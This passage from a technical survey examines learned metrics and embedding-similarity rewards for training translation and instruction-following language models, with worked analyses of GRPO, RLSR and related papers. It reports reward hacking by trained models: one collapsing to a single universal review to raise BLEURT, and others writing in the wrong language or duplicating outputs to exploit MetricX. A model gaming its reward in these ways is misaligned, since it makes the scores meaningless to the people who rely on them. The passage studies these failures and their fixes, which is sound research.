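$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{MRT}} + (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NLL}}$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{MRT}}$ is the risk computed with BLEURT, and $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NLL}}$ is the usual loss on the reference. A model that writes the same review for every input assigns almost no probability to the references. If the typical probability of a reference word fell from 0.5 to 0.001, the loss on that word would rise from 0.7 to 6.9, far more than the collapse could gain in BLEURT.

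At the best settings of $\lambda$, 0.4 and 0.6, BLEU and BERTScore stayed stable while BLEURT, COMET and UniTE improved. Wieting and colleagues had also kept the supervised loss when they trained on SimiLe. Stopping the pure BLEURT run before it collapsed gave larger gains on the learned metrics but lowered BLEU and BERTScore.

The other repair was to combine BLEURT with a second metric. The collapse raised BLEURT by 15% and lowered BERTScore by 107%, so a reward that gave substantial weight to both would have fallen. Training on BLEURT and BERTScore together raised COMET and UniTE considerably and mostly preserved BLEU and BERTScore. Training on BLEURT and COMET together raised COMET and UniTE by about 14.5%, or 7 points. The evidence is stronger for combining BLEURT with BERTScore, because that reward included neither COMET nor UniTE. The other reward included COMET, and UniTE builds on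 the same pretrained encoder as COMET.

With either combination, the entropy of the outputs rose to 11.55, the same as for the human references. This is the highest possible value for 3003 outputs ($\log_2 3003 \approx 11.55$) and means that the exact repetition had stopped, with practically no two outputs identical. A model that used one template and changed a single word each time would get the same entropy, so this result doesn't show that the translations were good.

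### Could a cosine have a universal translation?

BLEURT's formula allows an output to score well against every reference, because the joint vector $v$ need not depend much on the reference. A plain cosine is more restricted, because a frozen encoder gives the output one fixed vector, which can't point in the same direction as the vectors of many different references at once.

Let $u$ be the output's vector and $r_1, \dots, r_N$ those of the references, all scaled to length 1, with $\bar r$ for the references' average. The output's average cosine is then

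$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i u \cdot r_i = u \cdot \bar r \ \le\ \|\bar r\| = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i,j} r_i \cdot r_j}$$

The right-hand side is the square root of the average cosine between references. If that average is 0.10, no single output can average more than 0.32 across the test set, so a model whose real translations score 0.80 would gain nothing by producing the same sentence for every input. If the encoder gives nearly all sentences similar vectors and the average is 0.60, the limit rises to 0.77. A weak model whose real translations score 0.70 might then score higher by repeating one sentence. Anyone planning to use a cosine reward can compute this limit before training.

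The limit doesn't rule out smaller faults, such as a suffix that raises the score of a caption that already fits its image, or a separate stock phrase for each common topic. It also doesn't apply once a trained layer replaces the cosine. For example, the caption-only term in O'Neill and Bollegala's scoring layer could raise a caption's score against every reference.

Some other lessons carry over more directly. Yan and colleagues chose each checkpoint by the reward itself, which helps expose a faulty metric but is a bad way to choose a model for use. A likelihood loss should help with any reward, since it doesn't depend on how the reward is computed.

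### Disagreement as a warning, and its limits

The hotel reviews were easy to catch because every other metric fell. But agreement between metrics is much weaker evidence than disagreement. Yan and colleagues note that their method can't detect a fault that all the metrics share, and they found that metrics built on the same pretrained network, such as COMET and UniTE, tend to move together.

In *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) examined how far a metric can be trusted after it has influenced the output. They had a language model write 20 candidate translations of each English sentence and used a metric to pick one. For translations into Chinese, picking by COMET raised the COMET score from 87.22 to 88.38 and improved scores on several other learned metrics, but BLEU fell from 44.46 to 40.21.

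Pombal and colleagues then found that even for single sentences where chrF, an overlap score for short runs of characters, was the same as for the model's ordinary output, COMET was almost 2 points higher. A lead of that size would normally mean that people prefer the higher-scoring system about 95% of the time. Picking by BLEURT also inflated COMET, though by less. In a human-rated dataset, COMET was again too high for the quality that people saw.

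So a researcher who trains on one learned metric and checks with another may miss part of the problem. Pombal and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning. They expect weaker effects when a metric influences training than when it picks the final output, but the hotel reviews are at least one exception.

The 2025 WMT translation contest had a similar result. In *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) warned that their automatic ranking might favour systems that use metrics to choose among candidate translations. Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in that ranking for all but one language pair, but the human evaluation, reported in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025), rated it considerably lower than the best systems. The rankings alone don't show whether training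 on metrics caused the difference.

### Learned metrics as rewards for language models

Learned metrics are now common rewards for training language models to translate. *R1-T1* (2025) uses COMET with a reference translation, but warns that COMET's continuous scores may make training unstable. *MT-R1-Zero* (2025) compares an overlap reward, a learned reward and the sum of the two. The sum is a metric ensemble much like that of Yan and colleagues.

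Many languages have too few human translations to serve as references. For these, *Mending the Holes* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) used MetricX, which can rate a translation from the source sentence alone. The team trained LLaMAX3, an 8-billion-parameter language model, with GRPO. The table averages the results over 1,414 language directions. spBLEU is a version of BLEU that counts subword units.

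| Reward | spBLEU | Wrong language | Tokens per translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 17.27 | 7.67% | 83.02 |
| MetricX | 2.37 | 92.43% | 40.00 |
| MetricX + language check | 13.05 | 3.96% | 79.09 |
| MetricX + language check + word alignment | 19.49 | 4.44% | 65.24 |

When trained with MetricX alone, the model stopped writing in the requested language, because MetricX barely penalises this. On MetricX's scale from −25 to 0, a Korean translation scored −2.36 when the task was to translate into Chinese. The KL penalty used in training, with a weight of 0.01, was evidently too weak to prevent the collapse.

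In early experiments, a much smaller model learned to exploit MetricX by writing every translation twice. MetricX also accepts a reference as part of its input, and it treated the second copy as a reference that matched the first.

Liu and colleagues repaired the reward with two additions. An output in the wrong language gets the lowest score, −25. Otherwise the reward is

$$r = r_{\text{MetricX}} + 20\, F_1$$

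$F_1$ measures how many words of the source and the translation have a counterpart in the other text, judged by the similarity of their embeddings. It falls when the translation adds or omits something. It works much like BERTScore across two languages, so here a similarity score helped repair a model trained on human ratings. $F_1$ would also reward copying the source, so the language check is still needed.

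Without the word alignment term, the translations were too long and spBLEU was over 6 points lower. This version still scored slightly higher than the final one on xCOMET, a learned metric. Liu and colleagues relied on spBLEU to choose the weight of 20 because they expected training to inflate the learned metrics.

Their comparison with supervised training also suggests some inflation. They sampled 32 translations per sentence and trained the model, with supervised learning, on the one with the highest reward. This achieved 70% of the final method's gain in spBLEU but only 36% of its gain in xCOMET. Reinforcement learning therefore added more on xCOMET, the metric that more closely resembles the reward.

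Human raters did find an improvement over the starting model. For Azerbaijani to Portuguese, they preferred the trained model in 42% of cases and saw no difference in 34%. For English to Kannada, the figures were 51% and 39%. These are only two of more than a thousand directions, and the raters did not compare the trained model with the supervised version.

Google's *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026) has a broader human evaluation. Google first fine-tuned its Gemma 3 models on translations, then trained them on a combined reward from MetricX, chrF, an error-marking model, a judge of naturalness and a general reward model. MetricX scores improved for all 55 language pairs in the automatic test. For the largest model, the average error score fell 23.5%, from 4.04 to 3.09.

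Professional translators then marked errors in both models' translations for ten language pairs on a different test set. The largest TranslateGemma model did better than Gemma 3 in seven pairs, about equally well in the two into German, and worse from Japanese to English. Averaged over the ten pairs, its error score from the translators was about 9% lower. For English to German, MetricX's error score had fallen from 1.63 to 1.19, but the translators' score rose from 2.2 to 2.3.

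Google traced the decline in Japanese to mistranslated names, while other kinds of error became less frequent. The report has no human ratings of the fine-tuned model before reinforcement learning, so it is unclear how much the rewards contributed to the gains or to the mistranslated names.

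## Instruction following rewarded by closeness to human answers (2025)

In *RLSR*, Wang, Wong and Belkin (2025) trained language models to follow instructions by rewarding similarity to a single stored answer, even though two good answers to the same request may share neither wording nor content. A chatbot asked to plan a week in Lisbon, for example, has far more freedom than a translation system, which must preserve the content of the source sentence.

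Developers usually turn a pretrained language model into a chatbot by supervised fine-tuning, which is maximum-likelihood training on prompts paired with example answers. Reinforcement Learning with Supervised Reward (RLSR) uses the same pairs to compute a reward. The model writes eight answers to each prompt, and a frozen encoder scores each one by its cosine similarity to the example answer. Wang and colleagues at Inflection AI tried RLSR both as a replacement for supervised fine-tuning and as a second stage after it.

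They trained three base models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B, on 100,000 examples from each of two datasets, TULU and INFINITY. They don't name the algorithm when they describe the experiments, but they sampled eight answers per prompt, which suggests GRPO. Of the two encoders, all-MiniLM-L6-v2 has 33 million parameters by their count and reads up to 512 tokens, while Qwen3-Embedding-8B has 8 billion and reads up to 32,000.

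Wang and colleagues call the stored answers human-labelled, but people probably wrote only some of them. In *BLEUBERI*, Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) took 50,000 examples from five of TULU's sources and counted 45.2% of the answers as human-written. The rest came from language models such as ChatGPT. RLSR may therefore partly reward answers for sounding like ChatGPT, and that resemblance could also raise their scores when a language model judges them.

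### AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard

In AlpacaEval, a language model chooses between the trained model's answer and a fixed baseline model's. Such judges tend to favour long answers, so the main score is a length-controlled win rate, which estimates how often the trained model would win if length made no difference. For Qwen2.5-7B on INFINITY, this rate was 21.01% after supervised training, 26.34% after RLSR with the small encoder, and 30.73% after supervised training followed by RLSR.

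The table gives length-controlled win rates for all models. The last three columns show the small encoder's result first and the large encoder's second, except for the supervised training column, which has only one number.

| Data and model | Before training | Supervised | RLSR | Supervised, then RLSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TULU, Llama-8B | 0.16 | 4.08 | 8.61 / 7.22 | 10.82 / 10.56 |
| TULU, Qwen-7B | 8.98 | 8.28 | 16.43 / 14.23 | 15.72 / 17.49 |
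| TULU, Qwen-32B | 5.97 | 14.09 | 19.11 / 20.13 | 19.43 / 20.51 |
| INFINITY, Llama-8B | 0.16 | 14.92 | 11.17 / 10.83 | 24.70 / 30.51 |
| INFINITY, Qwen-7B | 8.98 | 21.01 | 26.34 / 30.36 | 30.73 / 31.85 |
| INFINITY, Qwen-32B | 5.97 | 37.10 | 35.94 / 42.21 | 45.28 / 46.53 |

Supervised training followed by RLSR beat supervised training alone in every row. On INFINITY, RLSR alone did worse than supervised training for Llama with either encoder, and for Qwen-32B with the small one. The choice of data mattered more than the choice between supervised training and RLSR. Using INFINITY instead of TULU raised the supervised score by 11 to 23 points, while replacing supervised training with RLSR never raised the score by as much as 10.

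Some of the gain from combining the methods comes from the length correction. For Qwen-7B on INFINITY with the small encoder, the uncorrected win rate was nearly the same after RLSR alone (22.57%) and after both stages (22.64%). The correction favored the two-stage model because its answers were shorter, averaging 1,576 characters instead of 1,785. With the large encoder, the uncorrected win rate fell from 34.96% to 27.56% when supervised training came first.

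Arena-Hard is a set of difficult user prompts, and a language model again judges the answers. RLSR beat supervised training there for every model and dataset, but all the scores were very low. With the INFINITY dataset, Qwen-7B scored 2.8 in creative writing after RLSR and 0.8 after supervised training. On a score that corrects for style, the figures were 2.3 and 1.6. The benchmark has 500 prompts, according to Chang and colleagues, so a difference of 0.7 points corresponds to only three or four prompts. Wang and colleagues report no human ratings.

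### Does RLSR teach more or change less?

Wang and colleagues also ran 18 standard benchmarks that don't need a judge. By their count, RLSR with the small encoder beat supervised training on 9 to 16 of them, depending on the model and dataset. The table shows results on five of these benchmarks for Llama trained on TULU with the small encoder.

| Benchmark | Before training | Supervised | RLSR | Supervised, then RLSR |
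|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 32.95 | 23.11 | 32.72 | 24.26 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 65.40 | 57.01 | 65.03 | 57.61 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 49.81 | 58.61 | 59.67 | 68.16 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 37.20 | 44.51 | 40.24 | 46.34 |
| IFEval (following exact instructions) | 17.99 | 58.39 | 20.62 | 62.71 |

On MMLU-Pro, RLSR scores almost 10 points higher than supervised training because supervised training lowered the model's score, while RLSR left it unchanged. When RLSR followed supervised training, the score again stayed roughly the same. RLSR therefore seems to have little effect on what the model knows, whatever its starting point.

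Still, training raised GSM8K scores by about 10 points from either starting point, perhaps because the model learned to present its answers better or to stop after giving them. Untrained Llama rarely stopped in time, and its AlpacaEval answers averaged 26,514 characters.

Win counts also don't show how large the wins are. Wang and colleagues count 12 wins out of 18 for RLSR in this setting, including one tie. But Llama's average score over the 18 benchmarks rose from 43.0 to 45.1 with RLSR and to 45.7 with supervised training. The supervised average is higher because of IFEval, which checks requirements such as a word limit or a given format.

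IFEval is the most direct test of instruction following in the set, and RLSR's result on it is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that RLSR outperforms supervised training at following instructions. With the large encoder, Llama's score fell to 13.67. One reason may be that a 120-word answer can be very close in meaning to a 100-word answer and still break a 100-word limit. Another likely reason is that Llama seldom produced an answer in the right format, which left RLSR little to reinforce. After supervised training had taught Llama the formats, RLSR raised its IFEval score further. The Qwen models started at 42 and 49, and on INFINITY they did better with RLSR than with supervised training.

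Chang and colleagues had a similar problem with Llama-3.1-8B. They thought it had seen little or no instruction data in pretraining, so they gave it supervised training before using GRPO. Supervised training before GRPO made the results worse for the Qwen models.

It is also unclear how much of the difference comes from the objective and how much from the strength of the training. Wang and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.00003 for supervised training, 10 times the rate they used for RLSR with the Qwen models and 30 times the rate with Llama. Their batch sizes imply about 390 updates per pass through the data with either method, but they don't report how many passes they made. A supervised run with a lower learning rate might also have preserved the MMLU-Pro score, but they did not try one.

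Results in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) make this plausible. Supervised training on 10,000 examples lowered Qwen2.5-3B's MMLU score from 66.8 to 66.1, while training on 100,000 examples lowered it to 60.4. So supervised training doesn't have to damage a model's knowledge, and any damage depends partly on the amount of training.

### What the small encoder can't read

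The small encoder ignores everything after its limit of 512 tokens. Wang and colleagues considered this enough for most outputs, although they let the models write up to 4,096 tokens. If an answer begins well and then cites a made-up source at token 600, the citation doesn't lower its reward. If the answer's advantage is positive, training makes the made-up citation more likely along with the good beginning.

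The limit may be even lower, at 256 word pieces, according to Hugging Face's *all MiniLM L6 v2*, a copy of the encoder's model card. The copy also lists 22.7 million parameters instead of 33 million and gives the intended use as encoding sentences and short paragraphs. In *Model Card describes input size as 256 but Tokenizer is using 512*, a user of the site, luciancap001, asked why the two limits differ. Tom Aarsen replied for Sentence Transformers, the organisation that publishes the encoder, that the training texts were shorter than 256 tokens and that the encoder performed worse on 512 tokens than on the same texts cut to 256. The organisation's software therefore cuts the input at 256 tokens, while other software may let through 512.

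So the small encoder either processed half as much text as Wang and colleagues state or processed texts longer than it was made for. On AlpacaEval, the answers of Qwen-7B after RLSR on INFINITY averaged 1,785 characters, or about 450 tokens at four characters per token. An encoder that stops at 256 tokens would leave out over 40% of such an answer.

The answer lengths suggest that the small encoder's input limit affected training. On INFINITY, RLSR produced longer answers with the large encoder than with the small one for all three base models (for Qwen-7B, 2,269 characters compared with 1,785). On TULU, where answers averaged about 1,000 characters and mostly fit within the limit, the two encoders led to nearly the same lengths. This would be expected if the small encoder did not reward text past its limit, although the encoders also differ in other ways.

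Wang and colleagues also describe the encoder's input in two ways. In the introduction, the encoder reads the prompt and the answer, but in the reward formula it reads only the answer. Including the prompt could help with short answers such as "Yes, on Tuesday", whose meaning depends on the question, but it would leave less of the small encoder's window for the answer. With a 512-token limit, a 450-token prompt would leave room for only 62 tokens of the answer. If the prompt filled the window, the encoder would read the same text for all eight answers and for the stored one. Every answer would then get a reward of 1, so the reward would provide no gradient for that group.

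### A penalty for repeated passages

Repetition had already been a problem with SimiLe in Turkish and in the X-ray reports, so Wang and colleagues penalize it. An answer gets a penalty of −1 if its longest repeated passage exceeds both 100 characters and 10% of the stored answer's length. If the stored answer has 3,000 characters, for example, the model can repeat a passage of up to 300 characters without penalty.

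The penalty is large compared with the usual differences between cosines. If seven answers score 0.80 and the eighth drops from 0.80 to −0.20 because it repeats itself, GRPO gives the eighth an advantage of about −2.6 and each of the others about +0.4. Small differences in quality among the seven would have very little effect on that update.

The search for repeats covers the whole answer, unlike the small encoder. Apart from the KL penalty, which had a weight of only 0.001, the search is therefore the only part of the objective that can discourage bad text beyond the encoder's limit. Like the ARN term in the X-ray reward, it finds only exact repeats. Wang and colleagues write that training was also stable without the penalty and that they included it as a precaution.

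### Is a larger encoder worth the cost?

The large encoder has over 200 times as many parameters as the small one, but its results were only somewhat better. With RLSR alone, it did better than the small encoder in 65 of 108 comparisons on the 18 benchmarks. On length-controlled AlpacaEval, it did better in three of six comparisons with RLSR alone and in five of six when supervised training came first.

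Wang and colleagues conclude that small models learn better from a small encoder and large models from a large one. Qwen-32B fits this, but two results on INFINITY do not. Qwen-7B did 4 points better with the large encoder, and Llama did almost 6 points better with it when supervised training came first. The length of the answers in the training data may matter as much as the size of the model.

The paper notes that RLSR needs more computation than supervised training but gives no figures. One pass through 100,000 prompts means generating and scoring 800,000 answers, whereas supervised training generates none. Chang and colleagues measured 0.039 seconds per answer for a reward model with 8 billion parameters and 0.0008 seconds for a fast version of BLEU. At these speeds, scoring 800,000 answers one at a time would take almost nine hours with the reward model and 11 minutes with BLEU. An encoder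 with 8 billion parameters probably needs about as much computation as the reward model, so it would save only the work of collecting human preferences.

### BLEU and keywords as rival rewards

Chang and colleagues returned to BLEU, first testing how often it agrees with people who had chosen between two chatbot answers. With reference answers from five language models, BLEU picked the same answer as the person in 74.2% of cases. Always picking the longer answer matched the person's choice in 65.1%, and two large reward models did only slightly better than BLEU. They then used BLEU as the reward for GRPO, training on the 5,000 prompts for which the starting model's answers had the lowest BLEU scores.

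Jiang and colleagues rewarded keywords instead. A language model lists the key points of a reference answer and picks out short keywords for each, which together make up about 15% of the text. For key point $m$, let $K_z^m$ be the sequence of its keywords in the reference and $K_y^m$ the sequence in the output. The content reward is

$$r_c = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{\operatorname{len}\left(\mathrm{LCS}(K_z^m, K_y^m)\right)}{\max\left(\operatorname{len}(K_z^m),\ \operatorname{len}(K_y^m)\right)}$$

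where LCS is the longest common subsequence, as in ROUGE-L. If the reference has the keywords "tram, castle, river" and the output has "tram, river", the score is 2/3. Writing "river" four times lowers it to 2/5, because the output's list now has five entries. Small programs, also written by a language model, check length and formatting for a separate style reward, and the total is the average of the two.

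The table compares these rewards for Qwen2.5-7B. Each column averages a different set of instruction-following benchmarks, so the numbers are comparable only within a column.

| Training | Chang and colleagues | Jiang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3 | 11.6 |
| Supervised, same prompts | 40.0 | 36.3 |
| Supervised, more training | 45.8 | 38.5 |
| Random reward | 35.3 | 12.6 |
| BLEU reward | 44.6 | 31.6 |
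| Reward model | 45.9 | 37.3 |
| Keywords and style | – | 39.8 |

Random rewards brought almost no gains here, and in Chang and colleagues' experiments they made the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model worse. This makes it more likely that RLSR's gains with Qwen models depended at least partly on the content of the reward, although Wang and colleagues didn't run this control. Training can still strengthen habits that the reward doesn't target. After training on BLEU, Qwen2.5-7B began 27.1% of its answers with "Certainly!", an opening found in under 1% of the references.

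How these rewards compare with supervised training depends heavily on how much supervised training the model gets. Using BLEU as the reward beat supervised training by 4.6 points when Chang and colleagues made one supervised pass through the 5,000 examples. When they gave supervised training as many update steps as GRPO, which took about nine passes, supervised training came out 1.2 points ahead. Jiang and colleagues' keyword reward stayed ahead of supervised training on ten times as many examples, but by only 1.3 points.

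Wang and colleagues may also have compared RLSR with weak supervised models. Jiang and colleagues started from the same Qwen2.5-7B and reached a length-controlled win rate of 30.0% on AlpacaEval with supervised training on only 10,000 examples, using answers written by GPT-4o-mini. RLSR achieved about the same win rate with the large encoder and 100,000 examples from INFINITY. The evaluations may differ in their details, but better reference answers might improve a model as much as switching from supervised training to RLSR.

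Reference quality may also explain why BLEU and BERTScore worked as rewards for Chang and colleagues, while ROUGE-L and BERTScore did not work for Li and colleagues, who developed PrefBERT. Supervised training on the references improved Chang and colleagues' models but made Li and colleagues' model worse.

Chang and colleagues also had two people compare 120 pairs of answers from the BLEU model and the model trained with a reward model. One judged the BLEU answer at least as good in 67.5% of the pairs, the other in 52.5%. Both were co-authors but did not know which model wrote which answer. The comparison did not include a supervised model. Neither team tried a sentence encoder as the reward, so there is still no direct test of whether RLSR's cosine does better than BLEU at this task.

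### Other sources of reference answers

A stronger model can write the reference answers when no stored human answers exist. In *Parent-Guided Semantic Reward Model (PGSRM)* (2025), a "parent" model answers each prompt, and a weaker "child" model trains with PPO, using the similarity between its answer and the parent's as the reward. The child still loses reward when its answer differs from the parent's by being better.

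*Reinforced Fast Weights via Next-Sequence Prediction* (2026) trains on ordinary text, so it needs no answers. The model predicts how a passage continues, and the reward is the cosine similarity between the hidden states of its prediction and those of the real continuation. On 12 long-text tasks, further training at test time with this reward gave an average score of 17.5, while a reward for exact matches gave 18.0.

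*Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax* (2026) applies a rescaled cosine to languages with little training data, after a first round of fine-tuning. The "alignment tax" is the loss of existing abilities during such training. Supervised training caused the same kind of loss in Llama on MMLU-Pro, but RLSR did not.

*Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward* (2026) adds the reference answer to the group of sampled answers in GRPO. This raises the group's average reward, so that trivial answers fall below it. RLSR uses a cosine reward instead, under which an added reference would always score exactly 1 and so have the highest advantage in its group. Each update would then push the model towards the reference's wording, much as supervised training does.

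## Similarity rewards adjusted for group-based training (2025 and 2026)

RLSR used the cosine between two answers as a reward without rescaling it. Other teams have changed the score before passing it to GRPO, partly because texts of the same kind often have similar vectors, so their cosines are all high and close together.

In *Shaping Explanations*, Pappone, Lazzaroni and colleagues (2025) subtracted each text's similarity to an average text from its reward and multiplied the result by 4. *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax*, a study on Tibetan, uses a reward that is zero below a threshold. Li and colleagues replaced plain similarity with PrefBERT, an encoder trained on quality ratings. Because GRPO rescales all rewards, some adjustments that look important have no effect on training.

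### What GRPO cancels

If every reward $r_i$ in a group becomes $a r_i + b$, with $a$ positive, the group's mean $\bar r$ becomes $a\bar r + b$ and its standard deviation $\sigma$ becomes $a\sigma$. GRPO's advantages therefore stay the same:

$$\frac{(a r_i + b) - (a\bar r + b)}{a\sigma} = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma}$$

Four outputs with cosines of 0.90, 0.91, 0.92 and 0.93 get advantages of −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, the same as four outputs with cosines of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Spreading out scores crowded near 0.9 therefore doesn't strengthen the training signal.

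The values of $a$ and $b$ can differ between prompts, as long as all outputs for the same prompt share them. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) relies on this for another kind of reward, in which a language model checks each output against a list of criteria. Each training step uses only a random subset of the criteria. All outputs in a group are scored on the same subset, so any scaling factor that depends only on the subset cancels.

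This only works when similarity is the only reward. If the similarity score is one term in a sum, its scale determines how much it counts. For example, *EAPO* (2026), a method for open-ended questions, adds four weighted rewards: a format reward, ROUGE-L, a neural similarity score and a grade from a language model. Doubling the range of any one has the same effect as doubling its weight.

### Subtracting similarity to an average text

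Pappone and colleagues trained a model to answer questions from the Italian medical-school entrance exam and explain its answers. They started with an Italian version of an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and trained it on 4 million tokens of textbooks. They then used supervised training on exam questions from 2011 to 2024, with explanations written by tutors, followed by 1,000 steps of GRPO with six outputs per question.

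If the model's explanation has the vector $v$ and the tutor's has $v^*$, the similarity reward is

$$R_{\text{sim}} = 4\left(\cos(v, v^*) - \cos(v, \bar v)\right)$$

where $\bar v$ is the average vector of a random set of texts from the data. Pappone and colleagues subtracted the second cosine because explanations generally have high cosines with one another, and they chose the factor of 4 so that the reward would mostly lie between 0 and 1.

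This subtraction lowers the reward for generic explanations and can change the ranking, because $\cos(v, \bar v)$ varies from output to output. Subtracting a constant would have made no difference. Suppose one explanation has a cosine of 0.90 with the tutor's and 0.80 with the average, while another has 0.88 and 0.70. The first has the higher plain cosine, but its adjusted reward is 0.40, compared with 0.72 for the second.

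The subtraction also makes a universal answer, like the hotel review that BLEURT rewarded, less profitable than it would be under a plain cosine. Let $\bar r$ be the average of the reference vectors after scaling each to length 1, and suppose that $\bar v$ points in the same direction. If the policy gives the same output for every question, its average reward is

$$4\left(\|\bar r\| - 1\right)\cos(v, \bar v)$$

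Since $\bar r$ can't be longer than 1, this is at most zero for any output that has a positive cosine with the average.

However, a copy of the tutor's explanation no longer earns the highest possible reward. If that explanation has a cosine of 0.80 with the average, a copy earns 0.80. A vector 10 degrees further from the average in the same direction has a cosine of 0.98 with the explanation and 0.68 with the average, and earns 1.20. Readable text with such a vector may not exist, but the reward favours exaggerating whatever makes the reference unusual, perhaps by using more technical terms. Pappone and colleagues didn't compare their formula with a plain cosine, so it is unclear whether the subtraction helped.

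### When the factor of 4 matters

The total reward also includes 1 point each for the correct answer, the required tags and a block of reasoning, so the factor of 4 doesn't always cancel. The table uses an example group of four outputs that all have the right format, two with correct answers and two with wrong ones. In each pair, one explanation scores 0.20 before multiplication and the other 0.15. The table shows how much higher the better explanation's advantage is than the worse one's within each pair.

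| Group | Without the factor | With the factor |
|---|---|---|
| Two correct answers, two wrong | 0.10 | 0.39 |
| Four correct answers | 2.00 | 2.00 |

When a group has both correct and wrong answers, the factor makes the explanation count about four times as much. When the answers are all correct or all wrong, the factor makes no difference and the explanation alone determines the advantages. The same difference in explanation quality then counts five times as much as it does in the mixed group with the factor applied. Pappone and colleagues acknowledge that terms with different ranges can influence their sum unevenly, and suggest better weighting as future work.

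### Results on the Italian exam

To compare the explanations, Pappone and colleagues had three language models judge pairs of outputs and converted the judgments into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players.

| Training | Elo |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 1466.8 |
| Textbooks | 1503.8 |
| Textbooks, then supervised training | 1484.7 |
| GRPO with a language-model judge | 1480.6 |
| GRPO with ROUGE-L | 1507.1 |
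| GRPO with similarity and ROUGE-L | 1542.3 |
| GRPO with similarity | 1554.4 |

On the usual Elo scale, the 47-point lead over ROUGE-L means the judges would prefer the similarity model in about 57% of comparisons. The 12-point lead over the mixed reward corresponds to only 52%, which is weak evidence that adding ROUGE-L was harmful. The similarity reward had practically no effect on accuracy on a set of reasoning questions, which was 0.581 with similarity and 0.580 with either ROUGE-L or the judge.

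A language-model judge used as the reward did worse than ROUGE-L, even though other language models evaluated the results. Its ratings also varied more between runs. Pappone and colleagues don't specify which judge they used during training, so this may only show that one judge worked poorly. They report no human ratings and no GRPO run with only the correctness and format rewards, so it's hard to tell how much any explanation reward contributed.

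### A threshold for Tibetan

The Tibetan study covers translation from Tibetan to Chinese and headline writing in Tibetan. The researchers first gave Qwen3-4B a short round of supervised training on 5,000 examples so that it would produce usable text. They then applied GRPO to about 90,000 translation examples or 15,000 headline examples. The encoder was a language model with extra training in Tibetan, which they had adapted on Chinese–Tibetan sentence pairs without any quality ratings.

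With $s$ for the cosine between output and reference, the similarity reward is

$$R_{\text{sim}} = \begin{cases} 0 & s \le \tau \\ \dfrac{s-\tau}{1-\tau} & s > \tau \end{cases}$$

The researchers say that $\tau$ corresponds to the minimum adequacy reached after the first round of training, but they don't give its value.

Above the threshold, the formula is only a shift and a positive scaling. If all outputs in a group exceed $\tau$ and no other reward differs, training proceeds exactly as with the plain cosine. If none does, every reward is zero and the group provides no gradient from similarity. The ranking signal changes only when some outputs fall on each side, as in this example with $\tau = 0.6$:

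| Cosine | Advantage with plain cosine | Reward with threshold | Advantage with threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | −1.39 | 0 | −0.73 |
| 0.58 | −0.28 | 0 | −0.73 |
| 0.62 | 0.28 | 0.05 | −0.24 |
| 0.70 | 1.39 | 0.25 | 1.70 |

The threshold gives the two worst outputs the same reward and leaves only the best output with a positive advantage. Training now makes the output that scored 0.62 less likely instead of more likely, even though it passed the threshold.

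This makes sense if the encoder can't reliably rank poor outputs. But it also removes the similarity signal from inputs so difficult that every attempt fails, and the policy may have the most to learn from those. Lowering the threshold during training wouldn't solve this by itself if the encoder's low scores are mostly noise.

The total reward is $1.5\,R_{\text{sim}}$ plus 1 if the output is entirely in the right language. The researchers call the language check a hard constraint, but similarity can outweigh it. A mixed-language output scores higher than one entirely in the right language if its $R_{\text{sim}}$, which ranges from 0 to 1, is greater by more than 2/3. Liu and colleagues used a stricter rule with MetricX, giving any output in the wrong language the lowest score.

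### Less forgetting, but worse translations

The main baseline was a model trained with supervision on all the same data. The table uses BLEU-4 for translation and ROUGE-L for headlines. CMRC, a Chinese reading test, measures how well the model kept its existing abilities. The last column shows how often GPT-5.2 preferred each model's output in direct comparisons.

| Task and training | BLEU-4 or ROUGE-L | Similarity | CMRC | Preferred |
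|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation, supervised | 0.6006 | 0.8282 | 41.82 | 59.2% |
| Translation, similarity reward | 0.4519 | 0.7164 | 46.97 | 33.5% |
| Headlines, supervised | 0.3095 | 0.6499 | 44.20 | 35.1% |
| Headlines, similarity reward | 0.2530 | 0.6404 | 45.10 | 51.2% |

In translation, supervised training beat training with the similarity reward, even on similarity, the kind of score the reward was meant to raise. A reward can only strengthen outputs the policy already produces, while supervised training gives it the right translation. For headlines, where many wordings are acceptable, GPT-5.2 preferred the model trained with the similarity reward.

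The similarity reward caused less forgetting than supervised training, especially in translation, but "without alignment tax" in the title overstates the result. On Chinese text from CMRC, the average loss per token rose from 2.61 for the original model to 2.85 with the reward and 3.25 with supervised training. The supervised model trained for three epochs instead of one, at a learning rate 40 times higher, which may explain some of its higher loss. But the two models' average KL divergence from the original on this text was about the same.

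The researchers also tried other rewards for translation. With the language check in place, using BLEU instead of similarity lowered the similarity score from 0.7164 to 0.6375, and using both lowered it to 0.6175. This comparison favours the similarity reward because similarity is also the evaluation measure. Removing the language check from the combined reward lowered the score from 0.6175 to 0.2312, so the check mattered far more than the choice between BLEU and similarity. No people evaluated the outputs.

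### Thresholds for single clues

*Omni-Perception Policy Optimization for Multimodal Emotion Reasoning* (Han, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same formula to parts of a text. Given a video with sound, the model generates an explanation of what a person seems to feel and names the emotion. GPT-5 first splits the reference explanation into clues, such as a frown or a trembling voice. An encoder compares each clue with every clause the model wrote, and the threshold formula converts the highest cosine similarity into a score for that clue. The reward is the sum of the average scores for visual, acoustic and emotional clues.

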